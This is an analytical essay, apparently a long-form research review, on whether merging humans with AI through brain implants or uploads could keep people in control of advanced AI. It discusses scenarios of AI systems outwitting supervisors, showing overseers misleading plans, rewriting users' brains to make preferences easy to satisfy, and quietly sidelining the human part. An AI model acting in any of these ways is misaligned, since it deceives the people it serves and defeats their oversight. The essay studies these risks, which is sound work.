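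Matt Angle, of the implant maker Paradromics, accepts the slow rate but still defends fast interfaces in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. Angle compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a detailed image to read the few characters on a number plate. An implant likewise has to record a lot of brain activity to extract a few bits. Angle adds that people want to experience their own actions, and that telling a robot to play golf is less fun than playing. These are good reasons to build better implants, particularly for paralysed people, but they don't suggest that implants would help anyone keep up with AI. Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports that the company's device can carry over 200 bits per second, but a person who makes ten bits' worth of decisions a second would leave most of that capacity unused.

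All these measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so Jiang allows that people could form plans faster than anyone has measured, which would help Musk more. But Jiang doubts that this planning is orders of magnitude faster. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold over evolution while their rhythms hardly changed, perhaps because the brain has to match the timing of the muscles. A better implant would also pick up words that the person considered and rejected, or moods they would rather not report. The person would still have to choose which of these to express, and choosing takes time. Software could save that time by acting on its best guess, as it does with the stray thought about lunch in Bashkansky's scenario, but the software would then make more of the decisions.

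The limit may not apply to a rebuilt or copied brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it", but he also said that nobody really knows why it exists. If living tissue causes the limit, new hardware might remove it. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would presumably make decisions at about 10,000 bits per second. So people who want to merge for speed may need to have their brains replaced or uploaded, which is much further off than implants.

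### Bostrom's doubts, and what has changed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that brain-computer interfaces would lead to superintelligence. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on the book, lists his reasons. Implants carried substantial health risks, and the brain's existing ways of getting information in and out were hard to compete with. The brain probably had other bottlenecks anyway. One brain also could not simply download information from another, because each represents concepts in its own way.

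The health risks look smaller now. Some of the threads in Arbaugh's implant retracted, but after Neuralink made changes, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company reports no serious adverse effects from the device. A healthy person would still have to accept brain surgery and then depend on the manufacturer. Zheng and Meister note that the main companies behind retinal implants have gone out of business, and their patients still have the abandoned hardware in their eyes.

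It is still hard for a brain implant to outperform eyes, ears and hands. An implant that only matches a computer mouse helps only people who can't use a mouse, though it helps them greatly. Bostrom's suspicion that there are other bottlenecks looks better supported now that Zheng and Meister have quantified one.

The lack of a standard format matters less now that software can learn an individual brain's code from examples. Jiang cites systems that reconstruct the meaning of language a person hears or imagines. Writing to the brain is harder. Jiang argues that a pianist's skill can't be transferred like a file, because it depends on particular hands, muscles and habits of correcting errors. Jiang leaves open whether facts and ideas could be written directly.

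### How far uploading has got

Bostrom was more hopeful about uploading, which he expected to succeed after enough gradual progress. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent review, counts a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might write just like them, but if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably invent one.

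To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity, map its wiring and run a working model of it. All three have improved a lot since 2008, but recording is far behind the other two. No method has yet captured every individual signal from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with 302 of them. Researchers have complete wiring maps of adult fruit flies, and AI has helped cut the cost of mapping each neuron from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. Computers have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. Researchers mainly lack the data to make such a model match a real brain, because they can't yet work out from the wiring alone how the cells behave. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate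 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. On screen, a virtual fly walks, cleans its head, turns towards a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, separates what researchers had measured from what they had assumed. The wiring map covers 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections, but it doesn't show how strong each connection is or how learning changes it. A 2024 model from a Berkeley laboratory therefore gave every neuron the same electrical properties. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts. They then tested the model's predictions on live flies, and some were right and others wrong.

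That is a remarkable result from so little information. But it's a model of how flies in general respond to sugar, and a person who pays for an upload wants their own memories and character, which probably depend on the details the map leaves out.

Efforts to model the human brain are still at the data-gathering stage. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who spent a year reviewing the field is more optimistic and expects the first human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades", though not in the next few years.

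### Which would come first

If AI surpasses people within five years, implants will still be mostly in medical trials and no one will have uploaded a mouse brain. If it happens in the 2030s, as Kurzweil expects, a few healthy people might have good interfaces, but their brains would probably still make decisions at 10 bits per second. Merging has a reasonable chance of coming first only if AI takes until the middle of the century or later. When Bostrom wrote, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around mid-century. Most advocates of merging don't expect AI to take that long, which is why they consider merging urgent.

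The researcher who wrote the Asimov Press essay initially hoped that emulation would make AI safer, because AI models whose thought and behaviour came from human brains might share human values. The speed of AI development has made the researcher less certain of this.

Merging could come after superhuman AI, as long as it comes before such AI can settle the outcome on its own. That point could be long after superhuman AI arrives if people keep the machines under control in the meantime. But then some other method of control would have to work for years or decades, and advocates would need to explain why people should replace it with merging.

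### Whether AI could speed up the merger

Advocates can reply, with some evidence, that today's timetables for neuroscience ignore the help that AI will give. In 2023, a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years, and that having people check the traced neurons would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. The Asimov Press essay now estimates about five years and $100 million for the whole job, because of better microscopy, coloured protein labels and an AI tool from Google that does much of the checking.

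But AI also speeds up AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace superhuman AI is 10 years away and a deep merger is 30. If AI made both kinds of research three times faster, superhuman AI would arrive in a little over three years and the merger in ten. Merging would come first only if AI accelerated neuroscience more than three times as much as it accelerated AI research. It seems more likely that AI research would speed up more, because researchers can test new software quickly, whereas neuroscientists have to wait for animals to grow, patients to heal and long-term side effects to appear. Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first human implant to approval for a pivotal trial. Governments could change the order by slowing AI down, but then the slowdown would provide much of the protection.

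People would also have to control the AI while it did this work. A tool that traces neurons is fairly safe, because it does one job and people can check the results. A system that could fit decades of neuroscience into a few years would probably be very good at other things too. If people could direct such a system safely, they would have solved much of the control problem before anyone merged. Otherwise, an AI they couldn't safely direct might be designing devices that write to their brains. Engineers could test its designs on animals and small groups of volunteers, and checking a design is often easier than inventing it. But a gradual change in what users want would be hard to detect in a mouse or in a short trial.

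The plan works best if there is a period when AI is good enough to transform neuroscience but not yet able to outwit the people supervising it. Nobody knows whether that period would last long enough for surgery on millions of people. The companies that own the AI would make most of the decisions during that time. According to Observer, for example, OpenAI will help Merge Labs develop scientific foundation models, large AI systems that researchers can adapt to many scientific tasks. Future users of the device can influence those decisions only as customers and perhaps as voters.

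## Whether the human part would go on contributing

If people merged with machines before the machines pulled too far ahead, engineers or the machines themselves would go on improving the machine part, while the living brain would stay much the same. The human part would then supply a shrinking share of the joint mind's abilities, and eventually the joint mind might do better without it.

### The bottleneck argument

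In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers a merged human and AI as one of five ways people might control a machine. He accepts that such a cyborg could have advantages at first, while the added AI is good at only a few things. But he argues that because AI improves and the brain doesn't, the human component ends up as "nothing but a bottleneck". He expects it to drop out of joint control "either explicitly or at least implicitly".

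Someone could remove the human part explicitly, by disconnecting the brain or reprogramming the machine part to stop consulting it. The removal could also be implicit, in which case the brain would still be connected and might still receive questions, but its answers would no longer change anything. The person could easily miss this, because being consulted feels much the same whether or not the answer matters.

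Yampolskiy used to be more hopeful about merging. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) listed it among the most promising responses for the medium term, though not for the long term. The two positions are compatible if merging helps only for a while.

The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that there will be such a useful period. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he points out that people have never merged with swords, guns, cars or laptops, although surgeons could put a gun in someone's arm if anyone wanted that. Merging with AI would be much harder, because it would require rewiring every section of the brain. He expects that by the time anyone can do that, an AI working alone will be better than an AI with a human attached. A few eccentric rich people might merge anyway, and they would be slightly less far behind the AIs than everyone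 else.

The point about swords and guns is fairly weak. A gun works just as well in the hand, so nobody has a reason to implant one, whereas many deaf people accept implants because nothing outside the body works as well for them. The prediction that the combination will be worse than the AI alone is more serious, and Yampolskiy's argument needs it too. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

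1. The machine part keeps improving long after the merger.
2. The human part stays about as fast and as capable as it was.
3. Beyond some point, consulting the human part makes the joint mind slower, or worse at what it does.
4. Somebody who would gain by leaving the human part out is able to do so, and nobody prevents it.

If all four premises are true, the human part stops contributing. The second fits living brains well, since people seem unable to make conscious decisions at much more than 10 bits per second. It might not fit uploads. Experiments can test the third. The fourth depends on competition and on who has the power to redesign the joint mind.

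### What it costs to wait for a person

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, gives the cost of a slow component. If h is the share of the work that needs the human, measured by how long a person would take over it, and the machine does the rest s times faster than a person would, then:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

If a job would take a person 1,000 hours, a machine that works 1,000 times faster could finish it alone in one hour. If 10% of the job needs the human, the person spends 100 hours on it and the machine spends 0.9, so the job takes 100.9 hours, which is about 10 times faster than a person alone. If only 1% needs the human, the job takes about 11 hours, which is 91 times faster.

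| Share that needs the human | Speed-up if the machine is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When the human does 10% of the work, replacing a machine that is 1,000 times faster than the human with one that is a million times faster makes almost no difference, because the human's part already takes nearly all the time. Cutting the human share to 1% makes the joint mind about nine times faster. So as machines improve, anyone who wants more speed has more reason to reduce the human's share of the work than to buy a faster machine.

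A rival who removes the person completely becomes faster by a further factor of 1 + h(s − 1). With a human share of 10% (h = 0.1) and a machine only twice as fast as a person (s = 2), the rival is 10% faster, and many people would happily accept that gap to stay involved. With a machine 1,000 times faster, the rival is about 101 times faster. Someone could therefore merge on reasonable terms and find them ruinous a few years later because machines had become much faster.

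The law assumes that the machine waits while the person thinks. In practice, it could work on something else, or guess the person's answer and carry on, going back only if the guess was wrong. That would save a lot of time, but as the guesses improved, the person would have less to correct. The calculation also assumes that the machine can do the person's share of the work at least as well. If it can't, removing the person makes the joint mind faster but worse, and a rival might gain nothing.

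### How teams of people and machines have performed

Chess is the usual example of a partnership between people and machines that was useful and then stopped being so. *Man and Machine* (2013) describes how average players with average machines beat both grandmasters and more powerful computers by knowing how to use their computers to explore particular positions in depth. Astral Codex Ten says that for about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of grandmasters and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. They no longer can, because the human adds nothing.

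Chess might be a special case, since it has fixed rules and machines can practise it endlessly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

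The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time at each of two tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

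They found some hope in how the work is designed. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. When the task was to create something, such as a text or a picture, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could have been due to chance. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance.

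Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse newer experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 results that also had a score for the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, but the analysis can't establish that the division was the cause. The agents may also have misread some papers, since people checked only 30 at each stage.

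*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven medical studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was sometimes real and sometimes simulated.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% |
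| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians were already at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four studies the AI was better, and letting clinicians decide gave worse results than the AI's answers alone. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, comes from only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

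A weaker partner can still contribute. Campagner and colleagues proved that when the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on is final, the person improves the result exactly when they are right more often than wrong in overruling the AI. The radiologists reading knee scans did not meet this condition. When they kept their own answer against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They could have improved on the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were, if they had better judged when to overrule it.

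Other recent work suggests this is difficult but sometimes possible. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found gains in image recognition that rose from 2.1% to 5.8% as the person and the AI differed more in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) looked at forecasting, where combining a person and an AI helps only if their mistakes differ enough. Current models didn't meet that condition, and prompts designed to make their mistakes differ from people's had little effect.

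*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a human-AI team can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone only while the AI's ability is below a certain level. Above that level, it is best to bypass the human. The level is lower when the AI's information overlaps more with the human's.

This result is awkward for advocates of faster brain interfaces. A person can correct a much more capable machine mainly by having information the machine lacks, and an interface that reads more of the brain gives the machine more of that information. Higher bandwidth, which Musk hoped would keep the human involved, might instead remove the main reason to consult the human once the machine has learned what the person knows.

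All these experiments scored people against a correct answer, such as whether a bone was fractured or a review was fake, and participants couldn't change what counted as success. So the experiments provide good evidence about whether people add skill to a stronger machine, but little evidence about whether people could still choose what the machine is for.

### Research that people direct

A person did choose the aim in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how he divided the work with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't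 work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

Alpöge also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them, which came from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". A machine-written draft of the whole proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the released version was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

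Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see this as "centaur science", in which people and machines together discover what neither could alone. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair for 2026, and Alpöge's substitute for the calculus was a real contribution. But chess also had a period of about ten years when human partners helped the machines. Nobody has reported how Claude would have done on the same problem without Alpöge.

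Anthropic's research shows how quickly the human share of work can shrink. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an estimate of the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in over 90% of the work. It did none of the work fully autonomously, which would have included identifying the problem.

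Even much of the supervision is automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and about 50 of these reach a human. People could hardly read all 100,000 without greatly slowing the work, so the company has them review only a small fraction, as Amdahl's law would predict.

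Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes people who supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one experiment, AI agents worked on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. People's only meaningful role was to choose the problem and decide how to score it.

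People may not keep even that role. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, and asked models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that models are better than researchers in general. But they are getting better at choosing a direction as well as following one.

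### Setting goals without doing the work

An advocate of merging could argue that the human part doesn't need to work, because it could set goals for a machine part that does everything else, as in Musk's comparison with the limbic system. Similarly, shareholders direct companies without working in them, though their power depends on laws that uphold their ownership.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that the human part can keep its influence without doing any useful work, if the machine part reliably pursues whatever the human part wants. Stating a goal is also quick, because at 10 bits per second a person can choose one option out of a million in two seconds.

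But Amdahl's law limits how often the machine can consult the person. Suppose the merged agent is willing to run at half the speed of a machine without a human part, so that the person can take as much time as the machine does. On the 1,000-hour job, that is about one hour if the machine is 1,000 times faster, and 3.6 seconds if it is a million times faster. In an hour, the person could study a short list of plans and ask some questions, but in 3.6 seconds they could only pick from a menu that the machine would have to write.

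Alpöge's goal suited this arrangement unusually well because he could state it exactly and software could check the result, regardless of why anyone wanted it. Few human goals can be stated and checked this way. A person who asks the joint mind to look after their family, or to make society fairer, has left most of the decisions open. The machine part will have to decide thousands of smaller questions about what counts as success, most of them without asking. The person could interrupt when something looks wrong, as long as they are still able to recognize the problem.

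A human part that only sets goals could keep real influence, but only over broad aims, and the quality of that influence would depend on how well the machine part worked out the details. A machine part that did this perfectly would already have to be aligned, and an equally aligned separate AI could serve the person just as well without a merger.

### Handing over one faculty after another

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how people might give up setting goals too, without anyone forcing them. In its scenario, people can upload and copy their minds. Engineers then learn to separate out individual faculties, such as language or arithmetic, and connect them to other minds. Faculties that follow a common standard are easier to connect, so they earn more. Uploads begin to pay for work they used to do themselves. Someone who needs arithmetic only for their accounts rents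 it from a company, and someone who needs to write a letter hires a professional language module.

Uploads hand over the management of their own lives last. Bostrom imagines certified executive modules that scan a person's goals and arrange their affairs to fulfil them. Each purchase makes sense because the module does the job better. Some uploads prefer to keep their faculties, like people who grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and lose out over time. The result may be a rich and very complicated economy with nobody in it who is conscious or whose welfare matters.

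Bostrom also describes a less extreme version, in which the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, intense work. Humour, love, games and friendship helped our ancestors survive, but they might not help in an economy of uploads. People now do many things that don't maximise their number of descendants, and Bostrom thinks this is possible because human reproduction is slow and evolution has not yet adapted people to modern life. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, so those that wanted the most copies could soon outnumber everyone else.

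One could object that useless activities have often survived because they impress others. A peacock's tail, for example, is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear. Perhaps uploads would write poetry for the same reason. Bostrom replies that they might prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a bank asks for an applicant's statements and ignores the expensive suit. Not every display is worth having either, since fashion and violence can also be ways of showing off.

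Efficiency might favour whole minds, because faculties that grow up together may work together better than parts from different suppliers. Companies employ permanent staff instead of hiring a contractor for every task for roughly the same reasons. Bostrom accepts this possibility. He uses his scenarios to weaken the assumption that evolution will naturally lead somewhere good, and they are plausible enough to do that, though he doesn't claim they will happen.

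Bostrom's story is more worrying for merged people than Yampolskiy's because it doesn't require a hostile machine. The human part would give up its influence in reasonable steps, each making the person's life easier. Altman's remark that social media feeds already determine how people feel describes an early and much milder case.

Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing such a competition. The losers may run out of resources and die, or they may survive and even prosper while their share of the total shrinks. Suppose merged people who insist on deciding things for themselves start with half of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 5%. After a century the merged people are about seven times as rich as they were, but they hold only about 5% of the total. They might live very well, but they would have little say over anything that depends on relative power,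 including whether their rivals continued to respect their property.

### Whether faster uploads would escape the problem

Uploading seems to avoid the bottleneck, because the human part would no longer be limited to the speed of a living brain. If the upload and the machine part both ran 1,000 times faster than a living brain, neither would slow the other down. Yampolskiy concedes in a footnote that uploading or genetic enhancement might address the problem, but objects that the result would replace humanity with essentially another species. That objection won't persuade anyone who thinks an upload is still the same person.

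A more practical difficulty is that running a mind faster doesn't by itself make it more capable. The people who judged hotel reviews were less accurate than the AI, and judging them a thousand times faster wouldn't have made them more accurate. An upload could use the extra time to think longer about each question, which would often help, but a slow, better-designed AI might still find ideas that the upload never would. An upload also needs computing power that a rival could use to run a program designed for computers. To keep up, uploads would have to be redesigned as well as sped up, and heavy redesign brings back the outsourcing that Bostrom described.

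Competition among uploads could also remove much of what people hoped to preserve. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that the winners would probably be groups of copies whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Shulman calls these groups superorganisms, a term biologists use for ant or bee colonies.

Deletion is useful because nobody works at their best all day. A group could save a copy of a worker at their most alert, start a fresh copy from it for each short task, and delete that copy when the task was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over. The group could also test new training methods or changes to the brain software on thousands or millions of copies, keep the few best and delete the rest. An upload that wanted to go on living would refuse to be deleted, and so would be less productive.

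In an open market, employers would keep making copies until wages fell to the cost of running an upload. Then even a modest advantage would let the superorganisms outbid everyone else for computing power, and uploads who insisted on surviving could no longer afford to exist. A country might ban the practice, but Shulman expects an economy of uploads could double in size every few weeks, so a country that allowed it could soon dominate those that didn't. Superorganisms would also have an advantage in war. If a first strike would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's own population, people who value their own lives would almost never attack, while a superorganism could treat the loss as routine and replace the copies afterwards.

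The argument depends on some uploads being willing to die like this, and some people already hold views that would allow it. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that continuity matters more than identity might think that being deleted while a copy from last night keeps running is no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier who would die once for a country might do it many times if other copies could carry on with the soldier's life. Only a few such people would need to upload, because they could be copied without limit.

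Shulman's scenario could preserve some human influence. A group that regularly replaces its members with fresh copies of the same saved mind can keep its aims stable for a very long time, which no living society can do. If the people who chose the first uploads chose well, those uploads' values might last. But the influence would belong to whoever was copied and whoever chose them, and nearly everyone else who had uploaded in the hope of having a say would have been outcompeted.

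### How strong the competition has to be

Yampolskiy, Bostrom and Shulman all assume that someone would gain from removing the human part and would be free to do so. Today that is often untrue, because laws require a doctor to sign a prescription and a judge to pass sentence, whether or not a machine would do it better. Most patients and defendants would probably be glad of that. Merged people could live under similar rules, or choose to be slower, as long as they had no rival who could harm them by being faster.

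Such rules become harder to keep as machines improve. A hospital that runs 10% slower because it waits for its doctors can easily justify the delay. If the delay made it 100 times slower than the hospital across the border, patients would start to leave, and its government would have to decide how much it was willing to lose to keep the rule. Bostrom and Shulman both conclude that only global coordination could reliably restrain this kind of competition.

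## Whose values the merged mind would act on

Even if nobody removed the human part and no rival were fast enough to threaten merged people, the machine part would still do most of the thinking and settle everything the person's goals left open. The merged mind's actions would therefore depend heavily on the machine part's goals. Advocates of merging expect the machine part to share the person's goals because it would be part of the person.

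### Why closeness doesn't transmit values

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, rejects this expectation. Bensinger argues that an unaligned AI would still be unaligned inside the body, since one thing doesn't take on another's values just by being close to it. Bensinger's comparison is with a tiger, which is outside the body, and a cancer or an influenza virus, which is inside it but no less harmful for that. Bensinger allows that merging might be a good idea, but says it can't replace a solution to the alignment problem.

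Musk could answer that with enough bandwidth, the machine part would know in detail what the person wants. But it could know this without caring about it. A fraudster who has studied a widow for years may know her wishes better than her children do and use that knowledge to rob her. Bensinger similarly argues that greater intelligence could help an AI model human values more accurately, but that the AI would act on them only if someone had trained it to.

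Advocates have a better biological example than the virus in mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy and descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Mitochondria now serve the cell, partly because they can't survive outside it and reach new cells only when it divides. A machine part that would cease to exist when its person died might likewise protect that person. But it might not act on the person's values, just as a farmer has good reason to keep a dairy cow healthy without running the farm according to the cow's wishes. An AI might also survive the person's death, because its makers can run copies of it elsewhere.

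A commenter objected that Bensinger had misread the proposal. According to the commenter, people who recommend merging mean linking a brain to a machine with so much information flowing between them that the resulting system contains a human mind, rather than putting a computer under the skin.

This correction is fair, but the commenter still didn't accept the case for merging, and offered a better argument against it. A person can have a working mind and no sense of morality, so morality isn't spread through the whole human brain. A system could therefore contain much of human thinking without the part that makes people decent. Even if it contained a decent person's whole mind, that person's alignment before the merger wouldn't show that the merged system was aligned. The commenter concluded that such a strange new entity would need study, and perhaps alignment, like any other new AI prototype.

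Two drugs that are each safe can be dangerous together, so testing them separately doesn't show whether a patient can safely take both. Similarly, the commenter argues that nobody would have shown that the joint mind wouldn't turn out badly. The commenter doesn't predict that it would, but the lack of proof is enough to defeat a claim that merging guarantees human values.

Another commenter suggested a design that might do better. The AI would have direct access to the person's preferences, and its designers would train it only to predict the results of possible actions. The person would judge the predicted results, and the AI would discard plans the person disliked and let them choose from the rest. If the person was too slow, simulations of their brain could do some of the filtering.

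The design has some appeal because an AI that only predicts has less reason to deceive than one that earns rewards for approval. But its inventor immediately saw that the AI might show the person something misleading, even without intending to deceive. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but looks excellent to the person. A search through 100 plans will probably not include such a plan, while a search through a million will find about 100, and the person would approve them all. A more powerful machine part can search more plans. Making sure that training had produced a pure predictor would also be an alignment problem.

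An AI that did try to satisfy the person could still go wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a machine whose goal is to satisfy human preferences, and which modifies people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. A separate AI would first need access to those brains, but the machine part of a merged person would already have it if it could write to the brain as well as read from it.

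### Starting from a human mind

The best case for expecting a merged mind to keep human values comes from a different idea, which Bostrom calls augmentation. It means taking a system that already has acceptable motives, most obviously a human being, and making it more intelligent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), a commentary on his book, lists it as one of four ways to give a superintelligence acceptable motives. The other three start with a machine and try to supply the motives by writing rules for it, confining its ambitions to a narrow task, or giving it a procedure for working out what people would want if they thought long and hard.

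If engineers can enhance a kind person without changing that person's kindness, they don't have to define kindness. Attempts to write values down have struggled with cases the rules didn't anticipate. A superintelligent robot that may not let any human come to harm might decide that the safest course is to put everybody in a coma. Programmers could add an exception for comas, but then they would have to think of the next case. A kind person doesn't need the exception, because they never learned kindness as a rule.

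Augmentation answers Bensinger only if the added parts have no aims of their own. Kurzweil's digital neurons might meet that condition if they only extended the brain's own processing. A complete AI connected through a brain-computer interface doesn't meet it, because it has whatever aims its makers trained into it. Musk proposes connecting a person to such an AI, so the augmentation argument gives his proposal little support, even though he describes the result as a layer of the person's own brain.

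Enhancement could also spoil a person's original motives. According to the commentary, repeated enhancement might exaggerate existing flaws, so enhancing a Florence Nightingale could be wonderful and enhancing a Hitler a nightmare. Most candidates would be somewhere in between. A slightly vindictive man does limited damage because he is busy, forgetful and no cleverer than his enemies, and enhancement would remove all three limits.

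The other danger is that merging corrupts someone who began with good motives. The commentary describes a hypothetical super-rational human who becomes an anti-natalist, believing it wrong to bring new people into existence, and decides that the best outcome is for humanity to end. This person might have made no mistake in reasoning, but started with an ordinary dislike of suffering and followed it much further than other people do.

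The merged mind's values could also change without any argument. People are kind partly because they need each other, get tired, fear pain and remember being weak. Nobody has a map of the brain that separates ability from motive, so engineers who removed those weaknesses to improve performance might also remove some of the kindness, with no reason to suspect it beforehand.

It would be hard to say when a person's values had been corrupted. If an enhanced woman stopped eating meat, her friends might call it moral progress. If she stopped caring about her friends, they would probably call it damage, though she might say that she now cared about everyone equally. People change their values throughout their lives and are often glad of it, so a method that froze their values completely would protect them poorly. But if the enhanced person's own approval were the only standard, every change would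 count as an improvement, because the person judging it would already have changed.

A commenter on Bensinger's argument proposed that a careful upload could avoid these problems. People would choose one human, upload that person and let them improve themselves step by step into a superintelligence. If the person was clever enough at the start, they might keep their goals throughout. The proposal has some logic, because an agent has to judge any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Someone who loves their children would refuse an upgrade that they knew would end that love.

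An upload would also have tools that no living person has. It could try an upgrade on a copy, question the copy for what felt like a year, and go back to the saved version if the copy had become less caring. It could also keep the original running permanently to judge its successors. These tools make uploading a more promising way to preserve values than attaching an AI to a living brain.

However, they depend on the upload's ability to recognise a bad change. At least at first, the upload would understand its own neural code no better than a person understands their own brain cells. The original could examine a slightly improved copy quite well, but a copy a thousand steps further on might have reasons the original couldn't follow, and might be able to talk the original into anything. If each version judged only the next one, every step could look acceptable while the total change was enormous.

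Even if the uploading plan worked perfectly, it would preserve the values of whoever was uploaded, and everyone else would have to hope those values included concern for them. The commenter called the strategy better than nothing but wouldn't choose it over any decent alternative, and expected AI to arrive long before uploading.

### How an existing device divides control

People already share control of brain-computer interfaces with software, in a small way. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) describes a system that reads the brain's electrical activity through the scalp (EEG). One neural network decodes the signals, and a second AI, the copilot, helps turn them into a finished action. The researchers built one copilot for moving a cursor to targets and another for picking up blocks with a robotic arm.

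With the cursor copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the rate they managed alone. The same participant used the robotic arm to move randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places, which they couldn't do without the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) shows a participant moving four blocks this way.

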